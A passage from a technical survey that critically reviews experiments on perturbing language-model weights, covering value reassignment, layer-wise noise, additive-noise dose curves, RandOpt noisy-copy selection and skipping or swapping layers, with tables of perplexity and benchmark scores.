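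The damage was more noticeable in task scores than in perplexity. Random values in the gate matrix lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 68% to 61%. Reassigning the 32 values lowered it to 24.5%, which is chance level. With those values reassigned, the model still scored 53% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, which is about twice what guessing would give. Aizpurua and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that the reassignment destroyed the model's factual knowledge.

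### Why sorted random values do so little harm

Aizpurua and colleagues use the sorted values to argue their main conclusion, that a model can do without the exact sizes of its weights as long as their order from most negative to most positive is preserved. In the middle of the Llama model, order mattered more than sign. Perplexity was 9.56 when they scrambled the order but kept every sign, and 9.13 when they shifted all values so that some changed sign but none changed rank.

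A simpler explanation for the small drop in performance in the sorted test is that the replacement stays close to the trained weights. The reported variances and distances imply a correlation of about 0.95 between the sorted replacement and the original layer-10 matrix, compared with about 0.1 for the unsorted values. A matrix that has a correlation of 0.95 with the trained one is equivalent to a rescaled copy of it plus an error about a third as large as the copy. So the sorted test hardly counts as replacing weights with noise, and one would expect a similarly small drop from mild additive noise.

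The two readings are hard to distinguish from these experiments because keeping the order almost guarantees a high correlation when both sets of values are roughly bell-shaped. Order may matter only because it preserves the correlation.

### Values that are too large

Keeping the weights in the same order did not protect the model when the replacement values had the wrong scale. The clearest case is the distortion that raised the Llama model's perplexity to 1,160 until rescaling undid the harm. It replaces each weight's magnitude with its square root and keeps the sign. This turns 0.0001 into 0.01 and 0.04 into 0.2, so small weights grow the most in proportion to their size. The 55-fold rise in variance means a typical weight became 7.5 times as large.

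The same distortion had little effect on SmolLM2 (31.5 against a baseline of 27.5). Its weights are much larger, and taking the square root of a larger fraction changes it less, so the variance rose only about fourfold.

Another set of tests shows how steeply the harm rises with scale. Aizpurua and colleagues passed the weights through the function tanh(αw), meaning to compress the largest ones. But the Llama weights are so small that this is practically the same as multiplying them by α. Read that way, the results form a series:

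| Size of the gate weights relative to the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.18 |
| 1 | 9.08 |
| 2 | 9.59 |
| 3 | 11.33 |
| 7.5 (the square-root distortion) | 1,160 |

Scale also helps explain why reassigning the 32 values did so much more harm than shuffling positions. The clusters vary greatly in size. In a typical gate matrix of a compressed 3-billion-weight Llama, 19 of the 32 values cover 90% of the weights, and very few weights have the extreme values. Random reassignment gives some extreme value to a cluster of a million weights or more. In the Llama 8B matrix, this raised the variance more than fivefold, so the noise was 2.3 times as large as the trained weights. The model's perplexity of 20.67 was also well above the 11.33 that came from tripling the trained weights, which would be expected if large noise does more harm than an oversized version of the right signal.

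The same problem affects a test that Aizpurua and colleagues regard as clean evidence that rank matters. They swapped values between clusters that were either neighbours in rank or far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, swaps between neighbours left perplexity at 9.08, while distant swaps raised it to 28.1. The figures were 27.6 and 294 in SmolLM2, and 12.3 and 718 in the compressed Llama.

A full shuffle of positions destroys the order at least as thoroughly as distant swaps do, yet it raised Llama's perplexity only to 9.82. Something besides lost order must therefore account for the rest of the increase from distant swaps. The most likely cause is again variance, since a distant swap can give an extreme value to a large cluster, but the paper doesn't report the variance for this test.

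A regression over 28 changes to the gate matrix gives stronger evidence for the role of variance than for that of rank. Aizpurua and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely each quantity tracks the rise in perplexity after accounting for the others. On the Llama model, the partial correlation was 0.97 for the change in variance and −0.56 for preserved rank. On SmolLM2, it was 0.17 for variance and −0.06 for rank, and the change in the mean was the best predictor, at 0.62. They call rank and variance "co-equal" factors, but that description doesn't fit either model's figures well.

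### Depth

The next table gives perplexity after changes to a gate matrix at three depths. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 1 is the second layer.

| Model and layer | Baseline | Random values | Random values, sorted | Order scrambled, signs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 1 | 9.08 | 2,260 | 11.30 | 9.64 |
| Layer 10 | 9.08 | 9.76 | 9.17 | 9.56 |
| Layer 30 | 9.08 | 47.3 | 10.00 | 13.18 |
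| Compressed Llama 3B, layer 1 | 12.32 | 28,315 | 102.6 | 78,847 |
| Layer 10 | 12.32 | 13.22 | 12.47 | 13.37 |
| Layer 26 | 12.32 | 293.7 | 13.35 | 19.56 |
| SmolLM2-135M, layer 1 | 27.52 | 42.6 | 28.5 | 36.6 |
| Layer 10 | 27.52 | 43.9 | 28.4 | 36.6 |
| Layer 28 | 27.52 | 70.0 | 39.4 | 665,943 |

In both Llama models, random values did the most harm in layers near the input, less near the output and the least in the middle. SmolLM2 was most sensitive near the output. Early layers may be sensitive because their errors grow as they pass through the layers that follow, but this doesn't explain the sensitivity of late layers.

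They also state that in every row, scrambling the order did more harm than preserving it, but layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. There, scrambling the order while keeping the signs gave 9.64, better than the 11.30 from the sorted values. A shift that kept the order but changed some signs gave 117.

Both tests scramble the order in that layer, yet one gives 9.64 and the other 2,260. An offset may explain the difference, because with only 32 random numbers for the whole matrix, the average weight can end up well away from zero. At layer 10 the random draw moved it by about 0.18 standard deviations, and the result of 117 shows that a shift does a lot of damage in layer 1. Independent noise in all 59 million weights would have almost no offset, so if the offset did cause much of the damage, 2,260 overstates what true replacement noise would do in layer 1. A position shuffle in layer 1 would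 settle this, but Aizpurua and colleagues ran those shuffles only in layer 10, and they don't report the means for layer 1.

Three layers are also too few to map a model's weak points. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, replaced each inner layer of SmolLM2-135M in turn with the average of the layers on either side, so the new weights were wrong but not random. Perplexity barely changed for layer 17, rose 6% for layer 12 and more than 600-fold for layer 11. The test text was only ten sentences, so the exact figures mean little, but it is hard to explain a hundredfold difference between adjacent layers by the choice of text. Noise may therefore do much more damage in some middle layers than in others.

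### Many layers at once

To see how errors accumulate, Aizpurua and colleagues replaced the values in one whole block after another, starting with the block nearest the output. They used sorted random values throughout, so this was still a mild form of replacement.

Perplexity rose 100,000-fold after two uncorrected blocks. It seems likely that the fourteen matrices in those blocks, which had the wrong mean and variance, produced vectors so large or so badly shifted that they overwhelmed the residual stream just before the model computed its predictions from it. The paper instead attributes the rise to errors that spread through later blocks, which seems less likely because these were the last two blocks in the model.

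When each matrix's original mean and variance were restored, the compressed Llama stayed within twice its baseline until about half its blocks had new values, almost as long as Llama 3.1 8B did. SmolLM2 was at five times its baseline after a third of its blocks had been replaced, and it collapsed after two thirds. The replacement ran from the output towards the input, so the early layers of the Llama models were still intact at those points.

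In an appendix, Aizpurua and colleagues report replacing weights in every layer. In a very small four-layer transformer with RMSNorm, trained for 1,000 steps, sorted random values in all matrices tripled perplexity, and the same values unsorted raised it 88-fold. The increases were much larger in two small pre-trained models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Random values that preserved the order, mean and variance of every matrix raised perplexity about 6,300-fold in GPT-2 and 1.8 million-fold in SmolLM2. Shuffling the same values raised it 650,000-fold and 8.5 million-fold, respectively.

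So keeping the weights' order, mean and variance is not enough to keep a small pre-trained model working when all of its layers are changed. Aizpurua and colleagues suspect that the large Llama tolerates changes to half its blocks because of its size, but they did not test this directly.

### What the theory behind these results covers

Aizpurua and colleagues prove only the two facts about RMSNorm from the previous section, on rescaling and on offsets, and neither concerns order. They offer three conjectures about the role of order, which they tested in the small transformers, GPT-2 and SmolLM2.

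The first conjecture is that a model's computation depends mainly on which outputs are larger than others. A direct test left the weights alone and altered the numbers entering the MLP while holding their overall size fixed. Distorting the numbers without changing their order always did the least damage, raising perplexity by 2% to 18% in the four models with normalization. The effects of changing the order were inconsistent across models. In the small RMSNorm transformer, shuffling the numbers raised perplexity 351-fold, while reversing their order raised it 2.2-fold. In GPT-2, reversing was worse (6.8-fold against 1.5-fold). The shift of four standard deviations that ruined GPT-2 counts against the conjecture, because it left the order of the matrix's outputs largely intact, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

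The second conjecture, which has good evidence behind it, is that normalization makes the overall scale of the weights unimportant but leaves the model sensitive to changes in the variance of a single matrix. Doubling all the weights worsened the performance of the small transformers with normalization by a factor of about 4.8, while the version without normalization failed completely. Inflating the variance of one matrix with the square-root distortion harmed all five models, and restoring the original mean and variance undid almost all of the damage.

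The third conjecture is that order, mean and variance are nearly all that matters about the list of shared values. The small transformers support this, since rebuilding the values from those three properties worsened their results by a factor of only about 2.4. But GPT-2 and SmolLM2 collapsed under the same treatment. Aizpurua and colleagues call these two cases uninformative because every whole-model replacement ruined both models. That may be too generous to the conjecture, because if it were right, this particular replacement should have been safe.

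They also consider whether sorting is safe simply because it moves the weights the shortest distance. They reject this explanation because a larger distance did not predict more damage in their regression. On the Llama model, a larger distance went with less damage after controlling for variance and rank. But inflating the variance also increases the distance, so the regression can't cleanly separate their effects.

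The paper's premise that sorting always gives the shortest distance is also false for clusters of unequal size. Suppose one weight in a thousand has the value 0 and the rest have the value 1, and the new values are 0.9 and 10. Sorting moves nearly all the weights from 1 to 10, while the reverse assignment moves them only from 1 to 0.9. This weakens the argument the paper uses to present the distance explanation, but it doesn't give a reason to accept that explanation.

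### Whole blocks and whole models

Few published experiments replace the weights in whole blocks of a language model with independent noise and then examine the text it generates. The closest ones randomize either an entire model or a small part of one matrix.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal vectors into separate features, on trained and randomized versions of Pythia models. The randomized models predicted text very badly but still carried some information. In the trained models, the features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the randomized models they mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Random layers evidently pass on which token they received without building anything more abstract from it.

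Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, studied how the result depends on the scale of the noise. They took eight trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and replaced everything inside the blocks with random numbers, at standard deviations from 0.005 to 1. The trained input embeddings stayed in place. For 96 long documents, they then measured two properties of the residual stream at each layer:

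- *Document distinguishability*: how far a document's average vector lies from the average for the other documents, relative to the spread of vectors within the document.
- *Document dimension*: the effective number of directions in which the token vectors of one document differ.

In the trained models, both measures settled early at moderate values. Of the 156 randomized versions, only 8 mostly stayed in that range. In another 58, mostly with small noise, the vectors of a document's tokens became more alike. In the remaining 90, mostly with large noise, the vectors spread out in more directions and documents became harder to tell apart.

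These two outcomes resemble the causes proposed in the previous section for repeated tokens and unrelated words. But Song and colleagues did not measure loss or generated text, so the connection is untested.

They also estimated that, near the region where trained models settle, small differences between paths shrink by about 1% per layer in trained models and grow by about 2% in randomized ones. Over 30 layers, a difference would shrink to roughly 70% of its original size in a trained model and nearly double in a randomized one. If damage behaves the same way, trained layers after a random one might partly correct its effects, while a run of random layers would make them worse.

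The only one of these experiments that describes broken text after true replacement noise changed very few weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, needed a damaged model for a repair experiment. They took Qwen3.5 27B, which has 64 layers, and overwrote eight rows of the MLP down matrix in layer 30 with independent Gaussian noise. Each row produces one coordinate of the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. They tried three noise levels on 24 easy mathematics problems, with four answers to each:

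| Noise, relative to the matrix's standard deviation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 69.8% |
| 20 times | 70.8% |
| 60 times | 66.7% |
| 200 times | 0% |

With 96 answers per row, the first three results differ by only a few answers. At the highest level, the model got nothing right. In a second test with a larger token limit, it failed all 64 problems. Every answer that reached the limit ended in a loop, and the others were broken text, most of it short.

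RMSNorm could plausibly explain the sudden failure. Suppose the stream has 5,000 coordinates of typical size 1, and this MLP normally adds 0.2 to each. Noise at 20 times the normal weight size puts values of about 4 into eight coordinates, which hardly changes the length of the stream. At 60 times, the values are about 12, and normalization shrinks the undamaged coordinates to 90% of their proper size. At 200 times, the values are about 40, the stream becomes 1.9 times as long, and the undamaged coordinates shrink to 53%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how noise in eight coordinates could shrink all the others, and why the harm would appear only above a certain scale.

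### When replacement causes collapse

Replacing one matrix in the middle of an 8-billion-weight model with noise of the normal size raised perplexity by about 8%. When replacing a single matrix there or in Qwen3.5 27B caused collapse, the random weights were several times too large, or two hundred times too large in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Replacing a single matrix near the input or output can cause collapse without such an increase in variance, though an offset may have contributed.

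Noise of an ordinary scale is enough to ruin the model when it fills many layers. The single-matrix results for layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B allow a crude estimate. If the relative increases in perplexity from random values in each of its seven matrices simply multiplied, randomizing the whole layer would raise perplexity from 9.08 to about 17. The model would be seriously degraded but would probably still write sentences. If randomizing each of the 32 layers multiplied perplexity by the same factor, the total increase would be a factor of several hundred million, and the model's predictions would be worse than a uniform guess.

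The estimate treats the matrices as independent, but they are not. It may be too high for one layer, since noise in Q and K matters less once V is random, and too low for layers near the input. Filling one whole block with matched noise, at each depth in turn, would test the estimate with little compute.

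## Experiments that add noise in increasing amounts

Additive noise leaves the trained weights in place, so an experimenter can increase it in small steps, record the model's score at each step, and plot score against noise level as a dose curve. Fan and colleagues tested three noise levels, which gave a rough curve for replacement noise in eight rows of a single matrix. Finer curves exist for additive noise in every weight of a model at once.

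### One random direction, scaled up

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested instruction-tuned models, which get further training after pre-training so that they follow requests. The three main ones were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion weights. For each model they drew one random number per weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. They kept this list of numbers, δ, fixed and added growing multiples of it to the trained weights θ:

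θ(α) = θ + αδ

The multiplier α is therefore the noise level σ. At each level they measured the share of benchmark items the model got right. These are the scores of Qwen2.5 7B in writing short programs:

| α | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.0045 | 0.54 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.0055 | 0.11 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

Five sixths of the loss happens between α = 0.004 and α = 0.006. Chen and colleagues use the word "basin" for the region where scores hold up, and describe scores inside it as "literally unchanged". That description fits the model's mathematics and general knowledge scores, which stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to α = 0.0015, but it is too strong for the coding score, which had already fallen eight points at α = 0.003.

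The paper is inconsistent about its noise levels. Its table of raw scores stops at 0.007, but according to the text, over 90% of random directions leave the same model's safety score exactly unchanged at 0.01. One noise level appears as 0.003 in the main text and 0.03 in the appendix, so the inconsistency probably comes from a misplaced decimal point. The table's scale is more plausible, because noise at 0.03 would be about twice the size of Qwen's weights if they are about as large as those in the Llama gate matrix, which have a standard deviation of 0.014. All of Chen and colleagues' noise levels for Qwen2.5 7B below are on the table's scale.

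They plotted only one direction per curve because different random directions gave nearly identical results. The curvature formula from earlier, applied to the weights instead of the stream, helps explain this. For small noise, the loss rises by about

½ α² δᵀHδ

where H now holds the curvatures in weight space. The term δᵀHδ adds up many curvatures, each multiplied by the square of a random number that averages 1. If 10,000 directions contributed equally, the sum would vary by only about 1.4% between draws.

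### Why scores fall off a cliff

When Chen and colleagues measured likelihood instead of correct answers, the curve was smooth. Each benchmark answer is scored right or wrong, and with greedy decoding the answer stays the same until noise changes the most probable token at some position.

Suppose a program has 100 tokens that must all be right, and at each one the right token scores 5 higher than the only alternative. Noise adds an independent random error to each of these differences. The last column is the perplexity of the correct program.

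| Standard deviation of the error | Chance that a given token is wrong | Chance that the program is right | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.007 |
| 1 | 0.00003% | 100% | 1.011 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 54% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 0.7% | 1.13 |

Perplexity rises by only 12% while the model goes from always writing the program correctly to almost never doing so. This drop in accuracy is steeper for longer answers, because each additional token is another chance to make an error.

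Noise does less damage to real answers, because a changed token doesn't always spoil them. With greedy decoding, noisy copies of Qwen2.5 7B answered one request in different words but with the same meaning. Chen and colleagues conclude that basins are more than a side effect of taking the top token.

Likelihood can also fall quickly. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, one normally and one with fresh noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the weights at every training step. The table shows their losses converted to perplexity.

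| Noise level | Ordinary training | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 23 |
| 0.015 | 27 | 23 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.025 | 101 | 26 |
| 0.03 | 437 | 29 |
| 0.035 | 1,652 | 34 |

If the curvature formula held at every noise level, doubling the noise would quadruple the rise in loss. The ordinary model followed this pattern at first, with its loss rising by 0.02 at a noise level of 0.005 and by 0.08 at 0.01. At 0.03, the formula predicts a rise of 0.72, but the actual rise was 3.03, so the errors must begin to compound somewhere above 0.01. The sudden drop in a task score can therefore reflect both the all-or-nothing scoring of answers and a breakdown in the model's predictions.

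### What makes a basin wider

Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models. The smallest, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin, and its scores began to decline gradually as soon as noise was added. The 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. Basins tended to be wider for easier tasks, and in both the Llama and Qwen models they were narrower for coding than for general knowledge.

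Comparisons between model families are less reliable. The small GPT-2 still predicted text well at σ = 0.015, more than twice the noise level at which Qwen2.5 7B could no longer write a correct program. But the two tests measured different things, and the relative error depends on both σ and the size of the weights.

The basin also widened gradually during pre-training. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer training might keep widening it even after the loss has stopped improving much. But they also cite a study that found that models pre-trained for unusually long were less robust to Gaussian noise, so it is unclear whether the trend continues.

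The two GPT-2 versions show that a network's design does not fix the width of its basin. At each step, noisy training computes the loss with noisy weights and uses the resulting gradient to update the clean ones. This favours weights that still work when all of them are slightly wrong. With no noise added to its weights, the version trained this way had a slightly higher perplexity than the other, 22 instead of 21.

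### The worst direction

A basin describes nearly all directions, but a few directions are far more harmful. Chen and colleagues searched for one by keeping δ the same length as a random δ and using gradients to adjust it until it raised the loss as much as possible. Along that direction, every score was already at its worst at the smallest distance they plotted, so the experiment doesn't show how short a harmful step can be.

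Random noise almost never points in the most harmful direction. In a space of 7 billion dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/84,000 of its length along any given direction. The harm from random noise depends on the average curvature of the loss, while a chosen direction can have the highest curvature. If the highest curvature were 10,000 times the average, a step in that direction would do as much harm as random noise 100 times as long.

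Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage from any change to the weights. Let S̄(θ) be the average score, between 0 and 1, of many noisy copies of a model with weights θ. Moving the weights from θ₀ to θ₁ changes this average by at most

|S̄(θ₁) − S̄(θ₀)| ≤ ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ / (√(2π) σ)

With σ = 0.003, the limit allows the score to fall from perfect to zero after the weights move only 0.0075. Random noise at that σ moves Qwen2.5 7B's weights by about 251 in total, over 30,000 times as far, and the coding score was still 0.80. The theorem guarantees very little because it holds for every direction, including the worst one.

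A large distance from the original weights also doesn't mean that a model is broken. At α = 0.006, where the coding score reached zero, the noise had a length of about 500. Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 1,821 between Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a working model with different pre-training. So good weights exist far outside the basin, though adding random noise is extremely unlikely to produce them.

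### Noise that improves a score

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked how often random noise makes a model better at a task. They defined solution density as the probability that a noisy copy beats the original by at least a margin m:

density(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here s is the task score and ε is Gaussian noise added to all the weights, with σ = 0.005. If the original model gets 70% right and 30 out of 500 noisy copies get at least 75%, the estimated density at a margin of five points is 6%.

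One experiment used 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the model with half a billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

If noise changed some answers without making the model worse on average, about half the noisy copies would match or beat the original by chance, and ties would raise the share further. The large model's share of 64% is therefore mostly evidence that it tolerates the noise. The share also increased with model size when copies had to beat the original by some margin, including five points, which is better evidence of real improvement.

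Gan and Isola also found that the improved copies were specialists, meaning that a copy that did well on one task often did worse on others. They ranked 500 copies on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, then computed

discordance = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two tasks)

The value is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size. The rankings would also be unrelated if all the copies were equally good and their scores differed only by luck on the test questions. The measure therefore can't establish specialization unless the copies' advantages persist on new questions.

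A small experiment suggests that varied pre-training affects whether adding noise can improve a network. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, then added noise to 1,000 copies and looked for ones that continued a straight line well. Without pre-training, none did. With pre-training on many kinds of curve, the copies produced many different continuations, including good ones. With pre-training on straight lines alone, the original was already nearly perfect, so adding noise didn't improve it.

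A method called RandOpt exploits the useful copies in language models. It makes 5,000 noisy copies of a model, tests each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. This raised the GSM8K score of a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 79.8% to 87.1%. Part of the gain was superficial. In an analysis with a strict answer checker, 19.0% of the questions became correct because the method fixed the format of the answer, and 12.3% because it fixed the answer itself.

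### The same noise level with opposite results

At σ = 0.005, Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B's coding score fell by half, while Gan and Isola found that many noisy Qwen2.5 models did at least as well as the originals. This difference has several possible explanations.

Model size explains the most striking figures, which come from the 32-billion-weight model. If the same drop in coding score takes twice as much noise in this model as in the 7-billion-weight model, σ = 0.005 is equivalent to σ = 0.0025 in the smaller model, where the coding score was still 0.83.

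The choice of task probably also matters. A program fails if any essential part is wrong, and an original score of 0.88 leaves little room for improvement. On Countdown, the 3-billion-weight model originally solved only 10% of the puzzles. Even harmful noise could raise a score that low if it happened to fix a common mistake, such as putting the answer in the wrong format.

The way the noise is applied is a less likely explanation. Both papers describe independent Gaussian noise added to all the weights. Gan and Isola ran their models in a 16-bit format, but rounding would not hide the noise, because neighbouring values near 0.02 are only about 0.0001 apart in that format. The released code could still differ from the description, for example in which matrices receive noise.

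The conflict is also unlikely to come from an unlucky draw, because Chen and colleagues' directions were so similar. Model size and task together could explain the difference, but no one has tested this directly. A direct test would need to give the same noisy copies of Qwen2.5 7B both the coding and the mathematics tests. RandOpt avoids the conflict because it uses σ between 0.001 and 0.003, where coding performance had declined only slightly.

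### Similar gains without changing any weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced large gains with RandOpt. They then left the model unchanged and, instead of adding noise to its weights, added a random number to the score of each token in the vocabulary before greedy decoding. Each simulated copy had its own set of random numbers, which it used at every decoding step and for every question. For example, one copy might always slightly favour "therefore" and another "so". The researchers kept the same selection and voting.

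The table gives the percentage of correct answers for OLMo 3 7B, an instruction-tuned model. Both noise methods started from 5,000 copies. The last column shows results for a simpler method, which samples 50 answers from the original model at temperature 0.7 and takes a vote without any selection.

| Task | Original | Weight noise | Score noise | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
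| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

The two noise methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Score noise was better in three and worse in three.

Voting can produce such gains without any expert copies. If 40% of the copies answer a question correctly and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, the vote is right even though most copies are wrong. Selection matters more in weak models. In a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, sampling and voting solved 24.9% of the Countdown puzzles, compared with 33.2% for weight noise and 40.4% for score noise.

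Dufour and colleagues also tested whether the selected copies were better on new examples. On Countdown, the best copy of OLMo 3 7B gained 11 points on the examples used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. Copies from the top 50 averaged 69.7% on new puzzles, compared with 69.4% for randomly chosen noisy copies and 67.7% for the original. So in this model, most of the apparent expertise of individual copies was luck on the selection examples.

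The poor results they cite from averaging the selected copies' weights are weaker evidence for their case. Averaging 50 independent draws shrinks the noise to about a seventh of its size, so the result should be close to the original model whether or not the copies were experts.

They then asked how closely small weight noise resembles noise in the token scores. Using derivatives, they predicted how each draw of weight noise would shift the scores if its effect were exactly proportional to σ. They counted how often this prediction gave the same new top token as the real noisy model, at positions where the noise had changed the top token:

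| σ | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

At σ = 0.001, the noise mostly acts as a simple shift in the scores. By 0.006, it causes changes in the model's computation that the simple prediction misses. Qwen2.5 7B lost its coding ability at about the same level, but the two models differ, so this is only a hint that the cliff begins where effects stop being proportional to the noise. Despite the agreement, weight noise and score noise are not equivalent, because the shift from weight noise varies with the text, while score noise is constant.

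Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful experts near the trained weights. The largest language model they tested had 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest density of useful experts in models with 32 billion.

### A search in 18 models

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the search for experts in 18 models with up to 27 billion weights. They made 300 noisy copies at each of several noise levels, selected the 20 that did best on 32 questions, and tested those 20 on 64 new questions. A copy counted as an expert if it gained at least ten percentage points on the new questions and still wrote reasonably varied text.

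On GSM8K, they found at least one expert in 12 models. On average, 20% of the selected copies were experts, but the share varied widely and did not rise steadily with model size. It was 87% for both Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen3.5 9B, 25% for Qwen2.5 7B and 12% for Qwen3.6 27B. In ten models it was at most 3%, which could be luck with only 64 questions.

Experts were much rarer for nine other behaviours, such as answering in French, talking like a pirate or copying the input. The search found experts in only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. Random noise evidently improves some skills much more often than others.

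Gröger and colleagues explain the difference by how precisely one must change the model to produce a behaviour. They taught the models each behaviour by learning one vector per layer and adding it to the residual stream at every token. They then scaled and rotated these vectors to measure how much they could change them before losing the behaviour. The search found experts for none of the quarter of combinations that tolerated the least change, and for 17% of the quarter that tolerated the most.

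Their GSM8K experts also partly resembled trained models. When an expert solved problems that the original model had failed, the model with trained vectors solved 1.36 times as many of them as chance would predict. The experts and the trained vectors also changed the stream in somewhat similar directions, with a median cosine of 0.23, well above what unrelated directions would give. So some noisy copies do gain a real advantage on new questions, even though voting over varied outputs explains most of RandOpt's gains in the models that Dufour and colleagues tested.

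### What a dose curve shows that a single collapse cannot

Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B could not write one correct program at α = 0.006, but still scored 0.80 on coding with half as much noise. If they had tested the model only at α = 0.006, they could not have ruled out that it fails at the slightest disturbance.

The curve also shows how much of the trained weights remains when an ability fails. If Qwen's weights have a standard deviation of about 0.014, the noisy weights at α = 0.006 still have a correlation of 0.92 with the trained ones. Yet giving one mid-depth matrix of Llama 3.1 8B values almost unrelated to its trained ones raised perplexity by only 8%. A small error in every matrix can do more harm than the almost complete loss of one, as expected if errors add up across layers.

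Abilities also fail at different noise levels. In the Llama and Qwen models, coding fails before general knowledge. At a high enough noise level, every score is at its minimum, so the order in which the abilities failed is no longer visible.

A model can score zero by writing fluent programs with mistakes or by writing degenerate text. An experimenter would have to record perplexity, repetition and samples of text alongside the task scores to find the noise level at which sentences break down.

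## Experiments that remove, skip or swap layers

Researchers can also disturb a trained model without using random numbers, by leaving out a layer, running the layers in a different order, or overwriting a layer's output with a fixed value. These experiments help separate the harm of losing what a layer does from the harm of adding something wrong in its place.

In a six-layer model, the main changes to the order look like this:

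| Intervention | Layers, in running order |
|---|---|
| None | 1-2-3-4-5-6 |
| Skip layer 4 | 1-2-3-5-6 |
| Swap layers 3 and 4 | 1-2-4-3-5-6 |
| Run layer 3 twice | 1-2-3-3-4-5-6 |
| Replace layers 2, 4 and 5 with copies of layer 3 | 1-3-3-3-3-6 |

Every layer that runs still has its trained weights, but some layers receive their input from an unusual place.

### Skipping and swapping

The best-known results date from 2024. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) skipped each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. They reported that the altered model had the same most probable next token as the original 72% to 95% of the time. This range evidently leaves out the first layer, because skipping or swapping it ruined every model.

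The models without a working first layer spread their probability over many tokens, so sampling from them should produce unrelated words rather than a loop. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer extends the embedding, converting each token's vector into the form that all later layers use. Swapping the last two layers also ruined some models' predictions, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept theirs. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than skipping one.

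Even 95% agreement means about ten changed tokens in a 200-token answer, before counting their effect on later tokens.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (first released in 2024), Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) altered runs of consecutive layers in the middle of Llama 2 7B. They scored each version on five benchmarks, scaled so that guessing scored 0 and the intact model scored 1. Skipping the layers did the most harm, followed by running them side by side on the same input and averaging their outputs, then running them in reverse order, then running them in random order (with scores averaged over ten orders). The layers evidently still contribute something useful when their input comes from a different layer than usual.

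A likely reason is that the middle layers share a common set of directions in the residual stream. Sun and colleagues found that the stream pointed in similar directions throughout the middle of the model, but in different directions in the first two and last two layers. A trained layer at the wrong depth therefore still adds vectors that other layers can use, while a layer of random weights does not.

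This tolerance varied little with model size but did vary between model families. In the appendix to *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights lost performance at a similar rate with the same share of their layers missing. Pythia 6.9B was more sensitive to layer order than the Llama and Mistral models were.

Performance fell most on school mathematics. In one example, the version of Llama 2 with side-by-side layers set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50, while the intact model got 49.50.

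### Is repeating a layer worse than skipping it?

The effect of repeating a layer depends on whether the copies replace other layers or run in addition to them. When Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre layer, the model's performance quickly fell to the level of guessing. This was the most harmful change they tried, and much worse than skipping the same layers.

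Replacing layers with copies of the centre layer does two kinds of damage. The model loses the replaced layers, and the copies repeatedly add similar vectors to the residual stream. If the centre layer added the same vector each time, nine copies would together add a vector nine times as long. Nine random layers with outputs of that length would together add a vector only about three times as long. Real copies don't add identical vectors, because each one changes the next one's input, but in this experiment the residual stream did drift away from its usual directions, and its variance rose sharply in the last two layers.

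Running a block of layers one extra time is much gentler, since every trained layer still runs. Let F(x) be what a block adds to the stream x. Normally the next layer receives x + F(x). After a second pass it receives

x + F(x) + F(x + F(x))

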